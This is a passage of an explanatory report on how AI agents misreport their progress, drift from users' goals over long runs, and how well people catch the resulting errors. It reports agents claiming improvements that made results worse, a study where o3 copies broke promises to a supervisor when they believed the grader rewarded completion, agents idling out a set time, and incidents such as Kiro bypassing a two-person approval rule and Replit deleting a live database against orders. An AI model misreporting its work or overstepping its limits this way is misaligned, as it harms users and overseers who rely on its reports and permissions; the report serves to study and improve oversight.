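In these examples, the record was enough to show that a claim was wrong. Sometimes an agent does what it reports but is mistaken about whether it helped. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to change a website's sign-up pages so that more visitors would register. The researchers prevented the agent from accessing the program that simulated visitors and counted registrations. In each run, the agent made one change per round for six rounds.

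The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but registrations did not rise in 56% of them. In one run, registrations rose from 33 to 47, 95 and then 104 as the agent removed steps and rewrote the landing page. It then added customer praise and an email field, which both sounded like good marketing advice, and registrations fell to 91. The agent's log listed six improvements, but the last three had each made things worse.

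Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. When the loop relied on the agent's own verdict, it kept every change, and registrations ended at an average of 77. When a stronger model judged the changes from the files and the agent's explanation, the average was 87. However, 44% of the changes it accepted had reduced registrations, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. When the loop kept only changes that had raised the registration count, registrations could not fall, and the average was 113.

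The stronger model made no such mistakes on another task, where success meant having certain visible features, such as a form with an email field. It could judge what was in the files but not how visitors would react. Similarly, the catalogue agent can check whether every lamp has a height listed, but it can't tell from the spreadsheet whether its new descriptions will sell more lamps. If it reports that they are "more persuasive", the owner should treat this as a guess until there are sales figures.

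This was a small pilot with one agent and three runs per method, and the researchers wrote the rules that determined how visitors reacted. The agent could not have known those rules, and some of its rejected ideas might have worked on real people. The measure of success was also so narrow that it rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which a real business might regret. The 56% rate is therefore specific to this setup, but the experiment shows how an agent can log many improvements while the result gets worse.

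### Time estimates

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs of the same tasks. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most forecasts were too long. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 13, 10 and 6 minutes respectively. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

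If errors of this size carried over to the catalogue, a three-day forecast could mean anything from one day to nine. But most of the timed runs were short, so the study can't show whether forecasts for multi-day runs are more or less accurate.

An agent's progress reports are hard to trust partly because a model has no internal clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that writing the same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and the prompt doesn't show which machine the model is running on. In the paper's tests of older models, forecasts of how long multi-step tasks would take were wrong by a factor of five to ten. GPT-4o reported afterwards that tasks lasting ten minutes had taken 30 seconds.

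Current agents are much better at estimating how long they have worked than how long they still need, because they can find times in their own records. When the record contained such clues, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of how long it had worked were typically within 7% of the truth. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed them, its typical error grew to a factor of more than five. An agent can usually tell its owner how long it has been working, but the owner could get this from a clock and needs to know how much time remains.

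A long running time doesn't prove that the agent was working, either. In another part of the study, the researchers told agents to work on a task for a set period. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in only 4%. But in 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs with clear enough records, the agent appeared to finish and then wait, using a command that pauses the computer. In another 74, it spent the last part of the run rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. The longest period was typically 16 times the shortest, but agents scored the same after both on nearly two-thirds of tasks. If the owner tells the agent to "use the full three days", the run may last three days without producing a better catalogue.

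### Stated confidence

The shop owner might also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates from three models on 100 difficult programming tasks, each taking up to about 15 minutes. One copy of a model attempted the task, and another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt.

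| Model | Average forecast after seeing the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models were barely more confident about their successes than their failures, so subtracting 40 points or so to correct for overconfidence would do little to help a user tell the two apart. When one successful and one failed attempt were picked at random, the successful one had a 51–58% chance of having the higher forecast, depending on the model, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Forecasts made before any work began did slightly better, at 53–64%, though the study was too small to establish the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution may distract the model from how hard the task is.

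Changes in confidence during a run were no more helpful. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked older models for a forecast after every tool call and found the reverse in the Claude Sonnet models, which grew more overconfident as they went. Only four of the ten models they tested were clearly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't settle which way confidence usually moves, but neither gives a user much reason to stop or continue a run because the agent's confidence has changed.

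Asking a model to look for faults worked better than asking it whether the work was correct. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs first, the share of failed attempts that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, an ordinary review gave a small fix that had failed an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting review gave it 25%, having identified that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. With GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the instruction to look for bugs lowered estimates for good and bad work alike, so the list of possible faults may be more useful to a user than the revised percentage.

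All these models are now several generations old, and their exact error rates probably no longer apply. The tasks were also short and technical.

### Does training reward the appearance of completion?

Many researchers suspect that agents overclaim because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a simple example in which a model gets some reward for putting its answer in a box and some for getting it right. If the questions are too hard, the model can only get the reward for the box, so it learns to produce boxed wrong answers.

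Something similar could happen with progress reports. If a grader sees only the closing message, "I reviewed all 60 files" may score better than "I reviewed 40 of the 60". On an easy job, an agent can earn the higher score by doing the work. On a longer job, the work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it takes no more than before. Smyth and colleagues propose this explanation for their results but did not test it.

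The best experimental support comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers took a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its reinforcement learning and trained two copies on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leaders preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy was then given a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The copy whose documents implied that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

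The copies differed only in the documents they had read, so the experiment shows that beliefs about the grader can change how honestly a model behaves. The growing gap also suggests that reinforcement learning made this o3 model more sensitive to those beliefs. But breaking a promise differs from misreporting progress. The copies were also unreleased versions of an older model and had not yet received any safety training, so agents on sale today may respond differently.

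According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a possible one. The result could also mean that graders are only part of the cause.

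Smyth and colleagues offer another possibility, which doesn't require graders to have rewarded false claims. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, training would never have taught them the difference between finishing a job and saying they had finished it. The difference would appear only later, when users gave them longer and more tedious work. Better graders would not fix this unless the training also included jobs that models were likely to leave unfinished.

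Neither account explains all the errors in agents' reports. A model that had simply learned to make its work look finished would probably not keep reporting an earlier stage after completing a task, as the newest models did in Wang and colleagues' customer-service test. It would also have no obvious reason to forecast 15 minutes for a job that takes six. Training incentives are a plausible cause of false completion claims, but the errors about stages and time probably also have other causes.

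## How do long runs drift from what the user asked?

An accurate progress report can still describe the wrong work, as it would if the catalogue agent had merged the mugs' colours. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to catch as it happens because it builds up gradually through steps that each look plausible. A check at the end may find it, but by then the agent has already done most of the work.

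### Drift, stagnation and changes of plan

A run can stagnate without drifting. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI safety by letting agents run real businesses, has an agent called Mona managing a café in Stockholm. Mona may well be pursuing the right goal, but it isn't reaching it. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in.

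Stagnation is easier to define than drift. *AhaBench* (2026), a test in which agents run a simulated vending business for up to a year, ends a run after 20 simulated days without a successful order. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes an earlier vending simulation in which every model had some runs that got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly linked to how full the context window was, so a user can't predict them from the length of the record.

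An agent can change its plan without drifting from what the user asked. If suppliers' websites block the catalogue agent and it takes the measurements from printed price lists instead, it is still doing what the owner asked. The same work can also be right at one stage and wrong at another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund whose real goal was to cut the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. They told the agents to pursue profit first, as a temporary step. An agent could correctly own polluting companies during that step, but it had drifted if it kept them afterwards.

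The mugs could be a similar case. The agent might merge the colours on the first day to write one description per design, and plan to separate them later. If the owner looked at the file that evening, they would have to ask whether the merge was temporary or a mistake.

### Five ways a run goes off course

Requests leave things out, and an agent may fill the gaps without mentioning it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, recounts that Mona, an agent that buys stock for a café, ordered 120 eggs in its first week of buying, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Other assumptions are harder to notice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a program that scores AI models, which doesn't say how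 to treat unanswered questions. The rule the agent chooses can reverse the ranking, but the program produces a neat table either way.

An early mistake can also spread because the agent treats it as settled in later steps. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent that ran an office vending machine and offered customers $50 of store credit for $1. When one customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent agreed to $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Each step more or less followed from accepting the original price. During the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent estimated the cost of the goods at about $493,345, against $40 of revenue, and asked the company for help.

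During a long run, an agent can lose the user's instruction. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to Fortune, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. That inbox was too small to need compaction, but her real one triggered it, and the shortened record no longer contained her instruction. In the messages Willison reproduces, she asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then ordered it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept deleting. She had to run to the computer to stop it. A trial on 50 products could also be too small to show the shop owner this problem.

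Agents sometimes pursue an easier measure instead of the user's goal. A customer had asked the vending-machine agent to include scores for trust and business in every message. Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed to focus far more on these scores than on profit. The agent awarded the scores itself, so they were much easier to raise than profit. It gave the customer with the $50,000 of credit ten out of ten on both. Reminding agents of the profit goal helped them return to it.

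Finally, an agent can go beyond the scope of its task. In the same report, an agent responsible for snacks drafted an email to MIT about licensing language-processing algorithms, because a customer had claimed to have a million dollars to spend on them. A human reviewer stopped the email. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more damaging case from 2025, in which Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. The agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

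These causes of drift overlap. The vending-machine agent made an early pricing mistake and also pursued flattering scores over profit, and either could have contributed to the loss. The cases show how runs can drift but not how often they do, because people report the spectacular ones.

### Measuring drift

Arike and colleagues made some of the first measurements of drift in May 2025. They gave AI agents acting as fund managers in a simulation one goal, such as maximising profit, and then a stream of news and emails favouring the opposite goal. The agents were never told to switch. The researchers measured the share of available money that an agent invested in line with its goal, first in a run without this pressure and then in a run with it. The drift score was the first share minus the second, or zero if the result was negative. An agent that fell from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

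The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 rounds of trading with a plain instruction to maximise profit. Also telling them that profit was the "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All four drifted to some extent. The researchers found signs that agents increasingly copied the pattern of their earlier actions as the record grew.

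Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models released up to late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 rounds, all except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift.

The researchers then had the newer models continue, for ten rounds, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. This supports the idea that an early error can shape what follows, even when the original goal is still in the prompt. A user who moves a troubled run to a better model, along with the old record, may therefore carry the drift over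 too.

In a longer version with a planned change of goal, most of the models that took over invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable shares they already held. Similarly, if the owner corrects the colour rule on the second day, the catalogue agent might apply the corrected rule to new products but leave the first 1,500 unchanged.

Some of what looked like drift came from the instructions. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did not fully return to the goal until the prompt stated that the budget included shares already held, after which it did so consistently. A similar experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting, so these results may not apply to spreadsheet tasks.

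In those experiments, the goal stayed in the model's context throughout. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens when compaction removes a rule, using seven models from the first half of 2026. In each session, an agent received a rule, did unrelated work and then got a request that would break the rule. One rule limited purchases to $100, and another required all emails to be in English.

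| What the agent had in front of it | Sessions in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The full record, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the record | 30% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |

The rate varied widely between models. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none. GLM-5.1's result was mostly due to its summaries. In a further test on company-specific rules, it broke the rule 7% of the time when working from its own summary and 53% when working from DeepSeek's. Models mostly still followed general safety norms, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number, because they do so without being told. They were much more likely to break company-specific rules, which are the ones a shop owner is most likely to care about.

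Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the standing instructions that the program always keeps, but it increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule was in an ordinary message from the user. Chen used short records and deliberately terse summaries, so the rates could be lower in commercial products. But a three-day run may go through compaction many times, and a rule can be lost each time.

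Tests of much longer runs are harder to interpret, because a poor result can come from drift or from ordinary bad decisions. *MerchantBench* (2026), for example, had eight models run simulated online shops for 365 days, in 48 runs.

### Four months in a San Francisco shop

Andon Labs also runs a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, through an agent called Luna. It gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. The shop opened in April 2026. Less than two weeks later, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported problems with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

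Luna also drifted, more slowly, from a rule it had made itself. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the employee's contract. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs announced this on August 13.

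The start of this drift is hard to date because it began with something Luna didn't do. At some point its policy called for more than another warning, but Luna just gave the employee another warning. Each warning would have looked like sensible management to anyone reading the messages that week. A human manager might even have chosen to be this patient, which would have been a legitimate change of plan, but as far as the published account shows, Luna made no such choice.

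Anyone with the rota could have spotted the problem by counting the late shifts, without technical knowledge. Correcting it still took months, even though the people responsible were running the shop as an experiment and had good reason to watch it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit, so it was also falling short of its main goal.

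Luna returned to its policy after a reminder, but corrections don't always last. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona, the café agent, wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee. After being told to stop, it did so again in a different colleague's name.

### When the user's standard moves

Users also change their minds once they see results, even when the agent has done what they asked. The shop owner might ask for "short, warm descriptions", approve the first ten, and then decide after reading 200 that they all sound the same and that customers need the dimensions first.

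In Anthropic's records, changed requirements caused 5% of interruptions, mostly in short programming sessions. Sun and colleagues instead studied cases where the user objected to a decision that the agent should have raised earlier. They took 100 real programming sessions, cut each record just before the user objected, and had reviewers confirm that the decision was already visible. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. Because the researchers selected for these objections, their sample can't show how often users simply change their minds.

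The owner could ask whether they would have rejected the description on the first morning. If so, the request probably left something out. If not, their standard has changed. The answer is not always reliable, because a preference can seem obvious once it has formed, but it helps distinguish a fault in the work from a new request.

An agent may also fail to act on a changed request. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, an agent pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers sent no message announcing the change, so users may do better to state a change openly than to edit the original brief without mentioning it.

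### Which kinds of drift a non-expert could see

The shop owner has a better chance of seeing some routes than others.

| Route | Possible form in the catalogue | What the owner could see |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | The agent treats all prices as including tax | Little, unless they compare prices with past invoices |
| Early error | The agent reads one supplier's inches as centimetres | Familiar lamps that are far too short |
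| Lost instruction | The agent stops asking before it deletes a product | The questions stop, and products disappear |
| Easier measure | The agent fills every blank with a typical value | A complete file with suspiciously similar measurements |
| Growing task | The agent starts writing to suppliers about discounts | Sent emails and replies from suppliers |

Early errors are relatively easy to find because they repeat, so checking a few familiar products may reveal hundreds of wrong rows. A lost instruction is easiest to notice when it required the agent to do something regularly, such as ask permission. If the instruction was "never use the word *luxury*", the owner has to remember it and search for the word.

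Swapped measures can be very hard to notice because the usual checks may still pass. Sun and colleagues planted 500 changes in working programs, such as accepting answers with a similar meaning when the requirements demanded an exact match. They kept only changes that passed all the existing tests. Filling a blank field with a typical value would also pass any check that only looks for blanks.

When a task grows, the effects tend to show up outside the file, in places such as email accounts and bank statements, where the user can read them without help. But they may show up too late for the user to prevent damage. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite orders not to change anything, and the founder found out only afterward.

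## How well do people notice errors and drift?

The shop owner could find many of the catalogue's faults by looking in the right places, but they may not look there. To find out how often people do, researchers ask them to check an agent's work that contains known errors. Two teams did this in 2026, one with short programs an agent had just written and the other with answers an agent had found on the web.

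Both studies used tasks that took minutes, and their participants knew more about programming or agents than many users do. The results therefore can't show how well a non-expert would notice errors or drift over three days.

### Errors that pass the visible checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how often people catch silent defects, which are errors that trigger no warning and pass the checks the user can see. They had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python build six small functions with a coding agent, including one that worked out what each member of a club owed and one that merged overlapping class times.

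Participants had a written list of requirements, the code, a place to run it on their own examples and a chat with the agent. Before they could hand in a function, it had to pass automatic checks. The researchers told them that these checks covered only the basics, so code that passed could still miss some requirements.

| Condition | The agent's first version | Automatic checks | How to find the fault |
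|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Meets every requirement | Pass | There is none |
| Silently flawed | Breaks a less obvious requirement | Pass | Read the code or test the right case |
| Visibly failing | Contains an obvious fault | Fail | Read the comment beside the failed checks |

Each participant met every condition twice, in two rounds of three tasks, and saw their first-round results before starting the second.

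In the billing task, the code had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The silently flawed version left out refunds as well as cancelled charges, so a member who had paid $50 and got $50 back would have a balance of $50 instead of zero. In another task, the flawed code listed each person only once across all classes, so anyone who attended two classes was missing from the second class's list.

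Participants readily identified faulty work when the checks failed. When the checks passed despite a defect, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate varied widely by task. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing code, but only one of 12 fixed code that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The 39% is an average over six defects, so a different set could have produced a much higher or lower figure.

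### Where the checking broke down

Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each of the 71 cases.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 |
| Participant checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
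| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28.

The most common failure came early, in 23 cases where participants did only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its code. These checks could easily miss the defect, even if repeated many times. In five cases, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they misread evidence that was on the screen.

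Participants who found errors often began by noticing what the supplied example left out. One saw that the example for a tagging task had no tags that differed only in capitalization, tried some, and found the fault. Another participant ran the supplied tests, saw them pass, and assumed the code was correct.

The shop owner could easily make the second participant's mistake. If they open ten products that each come in one colour, all ten will look right whether or not the agent has merged colour variants, and so would another hundred. They would learn more by opening one mug that they know comes in blue and green.

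Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks at a similar rate in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of cases), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases in the second round, up from 31% in the first. Some of the improvement may come from practice, and some from seeing their first-round results. One participant explained that failing a task they thought they had done well suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". People can evidently learn to check better within a single session, but users at home rarely get a list of the errors they missed.

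Participants spent about 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a defect, compared with 43% when they didn't, which is consistent with pausing to read and think. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although the longer time includes repairing the code. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate good checking from bad.

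### Confidence, skill and experience

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had left a silent defect in place. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 for defects they fixed and 4.1 for defects they did not fix. The figures changed little in the second round, although by then participants had seen how their first attempts turned out. On the class-times task, where 11 of 12 people handed in faulty code, average confidence was still 4.1.

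Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. But comparing ratings between people was not very informative, because they used the scale differently. They also gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a fault may itself make people feel thorough. The shop owner might still learn more from asking "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than "Am I sure?"

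Programming skill was linked to better detection. Participants who called themselves beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are imprecise because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI were not detectably more thorough or better at finding defects than people who rarely did. This fits Anthropic's finding that users do better when they know the subject of the task, whatever their job. After a year of using agents every day, the shop owner may learn how to word a request but be no better at spotting a badly encoded price.

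Everyone in the study had some familiarity with Python, so it has no results for people with none, who are the most important users here. Someone who can't read code would presumably do worse than the beginners at finding a fault that shows only in the code. But anyone who understands refunds could think of the right test for the billing fault, provided they had a way to run it.

The laboratory setting could have raised or lowered the detection rate. Participants should have been more alert because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, the researchers had warned that the checks were incomplete, and participants knew they were being studied. But they had no personal stake in the code, and one said they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious.

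### How long a warning lasts

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. Some did this on purpose when little was at stake. Others realised that they had done it only after something went visibly wrong. One said that the AI had cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it".

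Participants in the experiment fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people look harder, but that one success is enough for them to relax again.

The numbers don't fit this explanation neatly. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so a failure just beforehand raised the rate only modestly. If their extra care had simply worn off after a correct task, the rate should have returned to around 39%, or about four in 11, but it fell well below that. Perhaps a success soon after a failure is especially reassuring because it suggests that the problem has been solved. But the 11 cases came from only six people, who may just have been weaker at finding defects. The researchers call the result suggestive.

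The shop owner might notice a stoneware bowl described as porcelain, tell the agent, and find no mistakes in the next 20 descriptions. The owner still can't tell from those descriptions whether the prices are right.

### Checking a finished run

People can run the code an agent writes, but when an agent gathers information from websites, they often have only its answer and the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such runs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

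*The ordinary trace*

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping basket, save a website's tuna appetiser recipes to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, the result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of 12 at the aquarium task.

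Participants missed errors even when buying aquarium tickets, which takes no technical knowledge. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay a different price. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In the one failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a trace that listed three added items when the basket had gained only two.

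Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Some noticed a warning sign but carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

They also changed their minds about what they wanted, adding dishes after seeing a menu or asking for a different format. One received five of the six relevant recipes and judged that good enough. That was reasonable for recipes, but someone who adjusts their standard to fit the result will find it hard to notice drift.

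*Three shorter summaries*

The second study tested ways to make the trace less tiring to read. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text explained the answer and linked to the supporting screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that no guests would use the family's passes. The full trace remained available. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct.

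| Summary | Accuracy when the answer was wrong | Accuracy when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. With every design, people judged right answers far more accurately than wrong ones, and their usual mistake was to accept a wrong answer.

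*The redesigned trace*

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Each requirement got a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and users could click through to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
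|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when correctly rejecting an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign saved people about 40 seconds when they found an error, but it seems not to have helped them find more errors. Each percentage covers 48 judgements, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements. The published averages suggest that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each version of the trace, but rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the redesigned one.

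People missed as many errors as before but felt more confident. The study was too small to show how large these effects are. The rise in confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and participants may not have saved any time. They could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the two versions. The shop owner can't do the task themselves, because they don't know how to build the import file.

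### Why a reasonable-looking process persuades

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Judging the process is a sensible way to catch some errors. Another participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had skipped the step of checking whether the author of a review had children.

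But a good plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). The plan looks equally sensible in the other 40%, so someone who reads only the plan can't tell which runs contain a mistake. The flowchart, which came closest to showing the plan alone, also had the lowest accuracy on wrong answers.

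Supporting evidence can persuade people before they have examined it. Participants cited the presence of screenshots as a reason to accept wrong answers, although several had not looked at every screenshot. The ticks in the redesigned trace may have had a similar effect. They looked like an independent check, but the researchers had added them by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly described it as met.

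People also tended to check whatever was easiest to check. Most participants in the third study verified arithmetic, and some missed errors elsewhere in the same run. A total can be added correctly and still be wrong if the agent used the wrong ticket prices. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a trace records what the agent did, not what it missed. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

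In the catalogue, the trace for a lamp might show that the agent found the supplier's page, copied the height, converted it to centimetres and saved it. Each step is reasonable, but the height is still wrong if the page describes last year's model.

Hiding the process would not solve this, because participants needed it to understand the answer, even though it could mislead them about whether the answer was right. Participants using the specification sometimes felt lost without the sequence of events, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other two summaries.

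### What earlier research on automation explains

Engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago in factories, power stations and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise the automation and handle whatever it can't.

Operators use a computer because it makes decisions faster or better than they can, so they can't verify each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer in this way an impossible task. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study similarly approved a process because it looked reasonable.

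*Vigilance*

Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a source of information where very little happens. This decline in vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, is one reason control rooms have alarms. Telling users to watch more carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough when an agent runs for three days.

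An alarm works only for faults that someone has anticipated, and it won't catch a silent defect. Making people interact with the system isn't reliable either. Some plants required operators to keep a written log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Claude Code users who approve nearly every permission prompt may likewise not notice what they are approving.

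*Complacency*

People may also check less because the system usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested what causes it. They gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while the computer monitored four gauges for faults.

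Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer corrected most of them, and participants had ten seconds to notice each remaining fault and press a key. The researchers had told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of the group and nine for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

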